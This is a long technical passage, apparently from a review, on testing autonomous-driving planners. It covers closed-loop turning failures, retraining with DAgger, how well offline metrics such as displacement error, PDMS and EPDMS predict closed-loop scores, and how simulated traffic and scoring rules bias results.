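On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. For most models, 23 to 41% of turns passed from some starts and failed from others. The failing runs drifted away from the heading of the successful ones inside the junction, and the approach to the junction did not explain the difference. Ten metres before the junction, four in five runs were heading within 2° of the successful ones, yet two in five of these failed.

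To test whether heading errors cause failures, the researchers moved or rotated the car as it entered the junction on turns that a model normally passed. The table shows how many of these turns the model then failed.

| Change to the car | garage | Gao and colleagues' model | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotated 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
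| Rotated 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

Rotating the car by 4° made between a fifth and a third of the turns fail, but the direction of rotation that caused failures depended on the model. The 5-centimetre sideways shift shows that interfering with the car does not in itself cause failures. It does not show that position matters less than heading, because the shift is a much smaller disturbance than the rotation. Left uncorrected, a 4° error would move the car 70 centimetres sideways within 10 metres.

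The researchers also tried the reverse on 71 turns that had failed, rotating each plan, typically by less than 2°, to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human path. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3. A car on the road could not use this correction, because it has no human path to compare with, but the result shows that about half of these failures came from plans only slightly wrong.

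These results partly fit the classic account, in which a small error leads a model into unfamiliar situations, where it makes larger errors. But failing cars were typically only 0.2 to 0.5 metres from the human path when they produced their first bad plan inside the junction, closer than cars usually were during successful turns. Gao and colleagues found no evidence that late turn commands, infrequent replanning or flaws in the simulated images explained the failures, but they could not rule out excessive speed at the start of the turn.

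### Training on the model's own driving

Gao and colleagues then tried to teach turning to the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model was not designed for turns at junctions, and it passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. They retrained 5% of its parameters, first offline on human driving, which raised the pass rate to 51%, and then with DAgger, which raised it to 76%. During the DAgger stage, the model drove in AlpaSim, and a program labelled each position it reached with a path back to the line the human driver had followed.

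The final model also outperformed the original on the simulators where it had not practised, scoring 56% against 11% on Odyssey and 47% against 3% on HUGSIM. The labels from its own driving account for only part of the gain, since without them it passed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer turns, depending on the simulator. The closed-loop stage also added rules for controlling speed, but removing these made no clear difference to the turns.

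Small deviations at junctions seemed to cause the remaining failures, so the researchers trained the model on more of them. They pushed the car off its line near junctions and labelled the way back, producing what is known as recovery data. In tests with similar pushes, the retrained model completed 23 of 27 turns, compared with 14 for a control model trained for equally long without the new data. These tests alone would have suggested a clear improvement, but when the models drove unaided, the recovery data did not help on any of the three simulators. On HUGSIM, the retrained model's pass rate on turns was 17 percentage points lower than the control's.

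The model had apparently learned another shortcut. It was following the route line in its input more closely, and on Odyssey that line often lies metres outside the lane at corners. After this training, the model managed only 2 of 12 Odyssey turns that it had previously driven cleanly, but it managed 11 when the researchers supplied an accurate route.

They then shifted the route at random during training so that the model could not rely on it. Two versions trained this way had pass rates on Odyssey turns 8 to 9 percentage points higher than the models they started from. Most of that gain seems to have come from the extra training time, because a control trained for equally long without new data improved by 5 points. None of the versions with a shifted route was clearly better than that control on any simulator. The control was a single training run, though, so the comparison could have missed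 a small benefit.

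## How well offline scores predict closed-loop driving

Testing every candidate model in closed loop takes a lot of time, so developers would like an offline score that at least identifies the models that drive better. Researchers evaluate such a score by testing a set of models both offline and in closed loop, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means closed-loop results rise in a straight line with the offline score, 0 means there is no such trend, and −1 means they fall in a straight line. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. If the offline score measures error, a useful score correlates negatively with driving quality, and some researchers report only the size of the correlation, without the sign.

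### Steering error and completed trips

In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues compared offline scores with closed-loop driving for 45 networks that steered a car through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They varied the amount of training data, the depth of the network and the training method, and tested each network at several stages of training. A program with full knowledge of the simulated town controlled the accelerator and brake, so the test did not cover speed control. The closed-loop result was the share of 25 trips that the car completed in a town and weather that were not in the training data.

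The usual offline score, the mean squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the success rate. A straight-line fit to this score therefore accounts for about 15% of the variation in success rate (R², the square of the correlation).

Better test data raised the correlation more than anything else. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included the expert program recovering after the researchers disturbed the steering. It reached 0.77 with images from two extra cameras, pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera's view resembles what the front camera would show if the car had turned off its line, so this test covers some of the situations a drifting model reaches.

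Codevilla and colleagues also tried other error measures on the front-camera images. The average absolute error had a correlation of 0.61. Sorting each steering angle into left, straight or right and counting the mismatches gave 0.65. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over several steps, did not improve the correlation.

Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The one that crashed was trained on images from the front camera alone, and it could drive straight for a while before turning at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recording, the main visible difference between the two was one large error in a turn, which barely changed the average.

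The researchers calculated each coefficient after dropping the half of the results that were worst on that offline measure. This makes sense if the aim is to choose among good models, but removing the worst cases usually weakens a correlation. The 0.39 and the 0.77 also come from different selections of models, because the researchers selected the better half separately for each measure.

In a more practical test, the researchers used offline scores to pick the best driver from each of twelve small groups. Each group had two to four networks that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data. The network with the lowest squared error was the best driver in six groups, while picking at random would have found the best driver in four or five. Counting how often the steering was off by more than a tenth of the correct angle identified the best driver in ten.

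### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

In some comparisons, planners with better offline scores drive worse. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found this on nuPlan, a collection of 1,300 hours of recorded driving that comes with a simulator. nuPlan's offline score measures how closely a planner's path for the next eight seconds matches the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds and earns points for making progress, driving comfortably, keeping to the speed limit and maintaining a sufficient TTC. Causing a collision or leaving the road usually reduces the score to zero. The table shows results from 1,118 scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100.

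| Planner | Offline score | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned addition) | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 | 76 |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead at a safe distance, had the lowest offline score but drove better than all four learned planners. Dauner and colleagues report a negative correlation between offline and closed-loop scores but don't give a coefficient. For the six planners other than PDM-Hybrid, the scores in the table have a rank correlation of −0.77 with reactive traffic and −0.89 with log replay.

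PDM-Open, the planner with the best offline score, uses only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion as inputs, so it has no information about other road users. In one scenario, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed on the road, which gave it a low offline score and a high closed-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

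PDM-Hybrid shows that an offline score can double without any change in the driving. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates each one and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid uses a small network to adjust only the part of that path more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car makes the same manoeuvres, but the offline score rises from 42 to 84. Letting the network adjust the whole path raised the offline score slightly, to 87, but reduced the closed-loop score with reactive traffic from 92 to 58.

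PDM-Closed is partly optimising for the test, because it picks its paths with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's own closed-loop score. However, IDM has no such formula and still beat the learned planners. A larger limitation for lane changing is that none of the PDM planners, including those with the best closed-loop scores in the table, changes lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes.

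### Simulating each plan for four seconds

If distance from the human path is a poor guide, a tester can instead check what the plan would lead to. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents a benchmark that does this in four steps:

1. The planner receives camera images and other sensor data from one moment of a real recording and outputs a path for the next four seconds.
2. A controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the path, and a simple vehicle model moves the car accordingly on a map seen from above.
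3. The other road users repeat their recorded motion.
4. A program checks the simulated drive ten times a second for collisions, leaving the road and other faults.

The planner receives no new images during the four seconds, so the benchmark does not need artificial ones. A plan can also receive a full score without resembling the human driver's, for example if the human stayed in lane and the planner pulls out into a large gap.

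The total is called the PDM Score, or PDMS:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover.
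- TTC is 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold at any point and 1 otherwise. The threshold is one second.
- C (comfort) is 0 if acceleration or jerk exceeds set limits and 1 otherwise.

A safe and comfortable plan scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.92, if it covers 80% of the possible distance. The same plan scores 0.50 if its time to collision drops below a second, and zero if it causes a collision with another vehicle.

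Most recorded driving is too easy for this test. A rule that held speed and direction constant scored 79% on the full dataset, against 91% for the human drivers. The developers therefore removed scenes that this rule could handle, along with scenes in which the human scored badly, often because of labelling errors. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored 22% and the humans 95%. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a direction command scored 66%, well below the 83 to 84% of planners with cameras, so this shortcut is much less effective here than on nuScenes.

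To check whether PDMS predicts closed-loop performance, its developers ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners through 396 nuPlan scenarios, both offline and in closed loop. PDMS correlated more strongly with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's own offline score did, both overall and within each of the five types of planner. The agreement was better when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, which fits the earlier account of errors growing over time.

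This is good evidence that PDMS improves on displacement error, but PDMS and the closed-loop score are not independent. PDMS is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score and shares most of its components, so any weakness in how those components are defined affects both scores. The closed-loop runs also used log replay by default. Switching to reactive traffic made little difference, though the reactive vehicles only followed the IDM formula.

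Neither score penalizes the ego vehicle when another car hits it from behind, a shared weakness that matters a great deal for lane changing. In Model B's five dangerous decisions from the earlier example, the replayed car would hit the ego vehicle from behind, but the benchmark might not count the crash. *NAVSIM* acknowledges that the scene behind the car matters little to the score. This may explain why LTF, a planner with only forward-facing cameras, scored 83.8, about the same as planners with cameras all round.

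### Testing the plan again from nearby positions

A single plan from the human driver's position cannot show whether the planner would recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, add a second stage to test this. Before testing any planner, they choose positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side and at intervals of 5 metres along the road. They then generate camera images for each position with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs so that it can be rendered from new viewpoints.

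The planner is first scored on the real scene, as in NAVSIM. It then plans again from each of the prepared positions. Positions closer to where the first plan would have taken the car count for more. A position at distance d from that point has a weight proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores.

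Suppose a planner scores 0.9 on the real scene. It also scores 0.9 from the nearest prepared position, which has a weight of 0.8, but only 0.2 from another, which has a weight of 0.2. The second-stage average is 0.76, so the final score is 0.9 × 0.76, or 0.68. A planner that scored well only along the human driver's path would have a much lower final score.

Each stage uses an extended version of PDMS, called EPDMS:

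EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving against traffic, and TLC penalises running a red light. LK stands for lane keeping, and HC and EC measure comfort. EPDMS also does not count a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing the centre line to pass a parked van, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may also leave real mistakes unpenalised, since human driving is not always safe.

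Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 (R² of 0.8) with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 (R² of 0.7) for the one-stage score. If the planners' closed-loop scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions would typically be off by about 11 points with the one-stage score and about 9 with the two-stage score. The second stage therefore improves prediction moderately. Two-stage scoring needs about 13 plans per scenario, whereas a full eight-second simulation needs 80.

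The figure of 0.89 is probably somewhat optimistic, for three reasons. The 83 planners are variants of only five designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 unrelated ones would. Cao and colleagues chose the σ and the method of combining the stages that gave the best correlation, apparently with the same planners. They also left out three parts of EPDMS (red lights, lane keeping and one comfort measure) because nuPlan does not support them in closed loop.

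The correlation also does not measure the effect of the artificial images, because the planners in this comparison received the exact positions of other road users instead of camera views. Cao and colleagues tested the images separately with LTF. It scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on artificial ones from the same positions, so the artificial images themselves had little effect. The score fell to 44.2 when the positions were shifted. Every planner on their public leaderboard scored lower in the second stage on staying on the road, avoiding collisions, or both. This agrees with the closed-loop turning tests described earlier, in which models that did well on NAVSIM often failed ordinary turns.

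### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Cao and colleagues used the same source of recordings on both sides of their comparison. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, by a team at the engineering company Bosch, makes a harder comparison, using published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a CARLA benchmark whose driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for infractions. The team found eight planners with complete results.

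| Planner | PDMS | Collision score (NC) | Progress (EP) | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

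The rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score is 0.90, which is high for two benchmarks with different roads, images and traffic. Progress alone has a correlation of 0.83, staying on the road 0.71, TTC 0.59 and the collision score only 0.45. The Bosch team found that multiplying just the road and progress scores predicts the closed-loop ranking as well as the full PDMS, so leaving out the collision score does not weaken the prediction in this sample.

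Avoiding collisions is still important. The collision scores range only from 97.8 to 99.5, so they seem to have reached a ceiling, but UniAD falls short of 100 by more than four times as much as SafeDrive. A fourfold difference in collisions would be very large on the road, but it has little effect on the ranking because the planners' route completion and other infractions vary much more.

SafeDrive has the best scores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision (TTC), but comes only fifth in closed loop. The Bosch team blames excessive caution, which can incur Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, and both beat it in closed loop. The driving scores in the table also follow a version of the rules that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting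 points for it.

These coefficients are uncertain because they are based on only eight planners. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.98 for PDMS, 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the collision coefficient from 0.45 to 0.67. A single planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, which is close to some of the gaps between planners' scores that determine the ranking.

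For displacement error, the team reports a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score across seven planners, but the figures in their table give about −0.14. The conclusion is the same, since neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few planners. Neither is directly comparable with the 0.90, because only three planners appear in both samples and the driving scores follow different rules. Of those three, the planner with the largest displacement error drove best and the one with the smallest drove worst, while PDMS ranked all three correctly.

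### Comparisons within one model family

Developers often have to choose between versions of a single model, where a correlation found across different planners may not hold. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from two versions of their planner. They scored each one offline with a formula like PDMS and then let it drive on Bench2Drive.

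The total and progress scores correlated positively with closed-loop performance, but the collision and TTC scores correlated negatively, so checkpoints that looked safer offline tended to drive worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause is log replay, in which other vehicles do not make room for the ego vehicle as they might in the closed-loop test. Comfort also correlated negatively, probably because many Bench2Drive scenarios require sudden braking.

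All the checkpoints came from late in training, when the model had stabilised, so they probably differed little in ability, which would give chance more influence on their ranking. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose the checkpoint with the best offline collision score and assume it is the safest.

Waymo's scaling study, published in 2025, found a more regular relation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that Waymo's researchers trained models of one design with increasing amounts of data and computing power, and that offline error and closed-loop failures both fell along a power law. The curve has the form aCᵇ + K, where C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and K is the level that more computing cannot improve on. If b were −0.3, ten times as much computing would halve the part of the failure rate above K.

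The two findings are compatible because Waymo compared models of very different sizes, while Guo and colleagues compared models that were nearly equal. A large gain in ability improves both offline and closed-loop results. A company that is scaling up one design can reasonably use offline error to forecast how much the model's driving will improve, but that does not make it a good way to choose between two models of the same size. According to the Bosch team, the relation also does not hold between different designs.

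### Weighting errors by uncertainty

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) revisited Codevilla and colleagues' question with harder routes and networks that controlled speed as well as steering. They tested 82 variants of a planner called TransFuser on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The measures that had performed best in the 2018 study predicted driving less well here. The measure that sorted steering into left, straight and right had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score, compared with 0.65 with the success rate in the earlier study. The best existing measure reached about 0.61.

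Their own measure gives more weight to errors in scenes where the model's uncertainty is high. They run the model several times on the same scene, each time switching off a random selection of its internal units, and calculate the variance of its outputs. If the model makes the same error in two scenes but the variance is four times as high in one, the error in that scene can count four times as much. The idea is that rare and difficult scenes cause most closed-loop failures, and the model's outputs tend to be unstable in those scenes.

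This measure had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score. Aich and colleagues also created some of the 82 variants by switching off random units while the model drove, which might have favoured a measure based on the same technique. To partly address this, they applied the weights from one fixed model to all the others, which gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.73. Another concern is that they optimised the proportions in which the measure combines several errors, but describe no separate set of models for checking the result.

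On small remote-controlled vehicles, the measure did best in short tests with traffic lights and moving obstacles. On longer outdoor routes, the plain average error in steering and speed had a higher correlation with the driving score. A measure that needs no map or labelled vehicles is still attractive because it can run on any recording.

For vision-language models, the offline test often consists of questions about a scene, which is even further from driving. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) gave 15 such models 14,000 questions about road scenes and then had them control a car in 100 simulated scenarios. The smallest InternVL3.5 model had the second-lowest score on the questions but came seventh in driving, ahead of the larger Qwen3-VL 8B, which had scored about six points higher on the questions. However, the InternVL3.5 model's average driving score was only 1.2, compared with 5.4 for MiniCPM-V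 4.5, and differences among models that hardly drive at all are weak evidence of which would drive better.

### What a correlation leaves out

Even an offline score that correlated perfectly with a closed-loop score would only reflect what that score rewards. Most closed-loop scores combine safety with progress, so a faster planner can make up for extra collisions. Suppose one planner causes a collision in 5% of NAVSIM scenes and scores perfectly in the rest. Its average PDMS is 0.95. Another planner never collides but covers only 85% of the possible distance, so it scores (4.25 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.94, and ranks below the planner that collides.

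Closed-loop measures are also only loosely correlated with one another. In Codevilla and colleagues' tests, the average share of the route completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between infractions. An offline score that predicted route completion perfectly would therefore predict infractions only weakly. To support a claim about safety, a study would need to report the offline score's correlation with collisions separately and record enough collisions to measure it.

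A correlation also doesn't measure absolute risk. Suppose five planners crash on average every 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 kilometres, and an offline score ranks them in that order. The rank correlation is 1, even though the best planner crashes every 50 kilometres on average. It would still be 1 if all five crashed a thousand times less often.

Testers cannot read a crash rate directly from the offline collision score either. NAVSIM's standard test set has about 12,000 four-second scenes, or roughly 13 hours of driving. A planner that caused no collisions in any of them could still have a true rate of one in 4,000 scenes, which is one collision every four and a half hours of such driving. The scenes were also chosen to be difficult, so even an exact rate would not apply to ordinary traffic.

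Finally, a correlation measured on existing planners may weaken once developers optimise for the score. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition trained its planner to predict the parts of PDMS and choose paths accordingly, and Guo and colleagues trained theirs on the same formula. Such a planner may learn to drive better, or it may learn to exploit gaps in the scoring, such as the lack of a penalty for being hit from behind. Testers would have to keep repeating the closed-loop comparison with new planners to find out which has happened. Every full-size comparison described here also took place in a simulator, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts driving on real roads.

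## Closed-loop simulation and its own errors

Nearly all the closed-loop results described so far come from simulators, so they are only as reliable as the simulated roads, cars and drivers. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. They distinguish false confidence, which arises when a simulator is easier to drive in than the real road and some real failures never appear, from false alarms, which arise when it is harder and lead engineers to spend time on faults the car does not have.

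### One step of a simulation

The nuPlan simulator, described earlier, can repeat the following steps ten times a second. Each can introduce an error.

1. The planner receives an observation, which may be a list of nearby road users or a set of artificial camera images. nuPlan's list comes from software that also used later frames of the recording, so it is more accurate than anything a moving car could produce. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the list, the score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, fell from 0.67 to 0.64.
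2. The planner outputs a path. Many simulators pause while it computes, but a real car travelling at 30 m/s covers 6 metres in 0.2 seconds. Of the 179 studies in the review that tried to narrow the gap with reality, only two modelled computing time.
3. A controller turns the path into steering and acceleration. nuPlan accepts any series of positions as a path, even one that no car could follow, so it relies on the controller to prevent cheating. It also offers "perfect tracking", which places the car exactly on the planned path and can therefore hide a turn that is too sharp.
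4. A vehicle model moves the car. nuPlan uses a kinematic bicycle model, which has one front and one rear wheel that never slip. The car turns at a rate of (v / L) × tan δ, where v is its speed, L the distance between the wheels and δ the steering angle. At 30 m/s, with L = 2.8 metres, five degrees of steering would produce a sideways acceleration of 28 m/s², about three times what tyres can provide on a dry road. Without a limit on steering, a swerve could succeed in simulation where a real car would skid.
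5. The other road users move, either as they did in the recording or in response to the ego vehicle.
6. The simulator generates the next observation from everyone's new positions. Any error in the earlier steps affects this observation, so the simulator's errors can accumulate just as the planner's do.

### The same merge in three kinds of traffic

The fifth step matters most for lane changes. In one of Model B's dangerous decisions from the earlier example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when it pulls out 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 35 m/s. The merge in the motorway scene is gentler, with a gap of 35 metres and the car behind closing at 5 m/s.

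Under log replay, the car behind hits the ego vehicle in both cases if it held its speed in the recording.

Rule-based traffic responds according to a formula, most often the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) mentioned earlier. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, its gap s to the car ahead and the speed Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

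Here v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, s* the gap the driver wants, s₀ the minimum gap, T the preferred time headway, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable braking rate. The car speeds up on an empty road and brakes when the real gap is much shorter than s*.

With typical values (a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m) and a preferred speed of 35 m/s, the desired gap in the dangerous merge is 178 metres. The real gap is 15 metres, so the formula gives braking of (178 / 15)², or 141 m/s², which is harder than any car can brake. Even if the simulator caps braking at 9 m/s², the follower loses only 5.6 metres of the gap, because it reacts instantly.

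| The car behind | Dangerous merge | Gentle merge |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay at constant speed | Collision after 1.5 s | Collision after 7 s |
| IDM | No collision; formula demands 141 m/s² | No collision; formula demands 11 m/s² |
| Human who brakes at once | Needs 3.3 m/s² | Needs 0.4 m/s² |
| Human who brakes after one second | Needs 10 m/s², about the limit | Needs 0.4 m/s² |

Log replay therefore wrongly flags the gentle merge as unsafe. IDM makes the dangerous merge look safe because its simulated driver is never distracted and the scores described so far do not penalise the ego vehicle for making another driver brake hard.

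In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how well six learned traffic models, which are networks trained on recorded driving, respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording. They built 2,636 eight-second scenarios from nuPlan in which the ego vehicle does something that should make others react, such as changing lanes or slowing down. Under log replay, 83% of the scenarios contained a collision with the ego vehicle. This rate is not typical, because the researchers selected the scenarios for conflict.

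Other vehicles caused an average of 0.98 collisions with the ego vehicle per scenario under log replay and 0.14 with the best learned traffic. That is still about one collision every seven scenarios, far too many for conflicts that reasonable drivers should be able to avoid. The three networks with the fewest collisions produced accelerations outside the set limits 3 to 10% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the recordings. If some of those were emergency braking, these networks may have avoided some collisions in ways that a real car could not.

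### Traffic that favours certain planners

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that nuPlan's reactive traffic may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage, because the traffic and the planner follow a similar rule. In their results, the IDM planner scored 0.73 with log replay and 0.76 with IDM traffic, while UrbanDriver fell from 0.68 to 0.67. These scores fit the warning but are weak evidence for it, because a program that only drove straight ahead gained more, from 0.32 to 0.37.

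Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) provide a better test in *nuPlan-R*. They replaced the IDM traffic with a learned model and ran the same planners with each kind of traffic. The table shows the planners' scores, out of 100, on a set of difficult scenarios.

| Planner | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned addition) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
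| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 52.4 | 51.1 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 49.1 | 55.7 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Recorded human drive | 68.8 | 85.9 |

All three planners that use rules lost points, and four of the five learned planners gained points. On a random set of scenarios the changes were smaller, and PDM-Closed still scored higher than every learned planner.

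Peng and colleagues conclude that learned traffic makes the comparison fairer, and it did reproduce the recorded distribution of TTC better than IDM, which was too cautious. But learned traffic may have its own bias. Only the vehicles that interact most with the ego vehicle respond to it, and the rest repeat their recorded motion, which favours planners that stay close to the human path. The recorded human drive gained 17 points for a similar reason. It cannot adapt when IDM cars move differently from the cars the driver saw, so its low score with IDM traffic does not show that the human drove badly.

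### Models that learn the simulator's rules

The problem is greater when developers train and test a model in the same simulated traffic. This is common for lane-change models trained with reinforcement learning, often in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, or highway-env, a simple motorway simulator in which other cars follow IDM by default.

Suppose the reward function gives a point for each second at high speed and subtracts 100 for a collision. When the model makes the dangerous merge, the IDM car behind brakes instantly, so the model receives the speed points without a penalty. After thousands of repetitions, it has learned to merge into 15-metre gaps. A test with new traffic but the same IDM braking rule would again show no collisions.

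De Roodt (2025) explains in *Modelling Human Driver Behaviour in Highway Lane Change Interactions* that traditional lane-change models mostly aim to reproduce overall traffic flow, and often reduce the interaction between drivers to a one-way response. A simulator that uses such models can therefore predict congestion well but misjudge how one driver would respond to a cut-in.

A model trained in log replay can learn the opposite, that other drivers never make room. *DriveMLP* (2026) describes a planner that was trained in replayed traffic because its reward depends on the recorded human path, which would no longer be a valid reference if other drivers reacted. *CaRL* (2025) notes that even a stationary car can be hit in such traffic, so a model might learn that waiting is dangerous.

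Testing in unfamiliar traffic would expose some of these habits. The best version of CaRL, another planner trained by reinforcement learning, scored 93.9 on nuPlan with log replay and 93.1 with IDM traffic, so its result does not depend on one traffic model. However, both tests use nuPlan's scoring rules. In the turning tests described earlier, models also did best on their home simulators.

### Game-engine images and reconstructed scenes

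Models that drive from camera images also depend on how the simulator draws the scene. CARLA uses a game engine, which can show any situation from any angle, but its surfaces and lighting look artificial. AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey reconstruct scenes from recordings of real drives. Their images look more realistic, though the quality can drop as the car moves away from the recorded path.

Gao and colleagues left CARLA benchmarks out of their turning tests because a model can overfit to game-engine images and a few scripted scenes. But reconstruction also causes errors. When they replayed the recorded human drives, the simulators counted 11% of the turns on Odyssey as leaving the road and 12% on HUGSIM as at-fault collisions. These are false alarms if the human drivers neither left the road nor caused a collision.

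*Cam2Sim* (2026) more directly compares how a camera-based model steers in a real drive and in two simulations of the same road, one with ordinary CARLA images and one with images reconstructed from the recording. Both simulations have the same road layout, so if the model steers differently in them, the images are the likely cause.

### What the driving score rewards

Even a perfect simulator needs rules for scoring. Bench2Drive, the CARLA benchmark mentioned earlier, has 220 short routes. For each one, the driving score is

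route completion (%) × p₁ × p₂ × …

with one penalty factor p for each infraction. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.7 for running a red light or driving too slowly. The final score is the average over all routes.

Suppose one car completes a route but hits one vehicle and twice drives too slowly, while a second car gets stuck halfway without any infraction. When the score includes penalties for slow driving, the first car gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29, and the second gets 50. Bench2Drive reports slow driving separately, so under its rules the first car gets 60 and ranks above the second.

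The version of the rules also affects published results. Hydra-NeXt scored 65.89 under the older CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's, which also relax the time limit. Of two older planners, VAD scored higher than UniAD under the CARLA rules (39.4 against 37.7) but lower under Bench2Drive's (42.4 against 45.8). A score therefore means little unless the tester states which version of the rules applied.

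The score can also hide collisions. A car that hit one vehicle on every route but otherwise drove perfectly would score 60, about the same as Hydra-MDP. Reporting safety separately avoids this. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports one measure of progress and three of safety for 913 AlpaSim scenes.

A closed-loop score can depend heavily on what the benchmark's designers add to the scene. HUGSIM's designers inserted extra vehicles into 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios one of these steers towards the ego vehicle. Gao and colleagues found that the recorded human drive scored 0.88 in scenarios without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in those with them. The 0.15 doesn't measure human skill, because the replayed car cannot avoid a vehicle that was not there when the human drove. But it shows that HUGSIM's overall score mainly measures how a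 model responds to inserted vehicles. The models garage and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46 overall, although WA-JEPA passed many more of the turns.

### A real car against a virtual one

A project at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, took lane-change models from offline evaluation through simulation to a real car. *Development of Machine-Learning Models for Autonomous Vehicle Decisions on Weaving Sections* (Lin, 2024) examines weaving sections, short stretches of motorway where cars joining and leaving must cross paths. Lin built one model for leaving the motorway and another for joining it, using 285 lane changes from a study of 108 drivers. Both models were 81% accurate, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.88.

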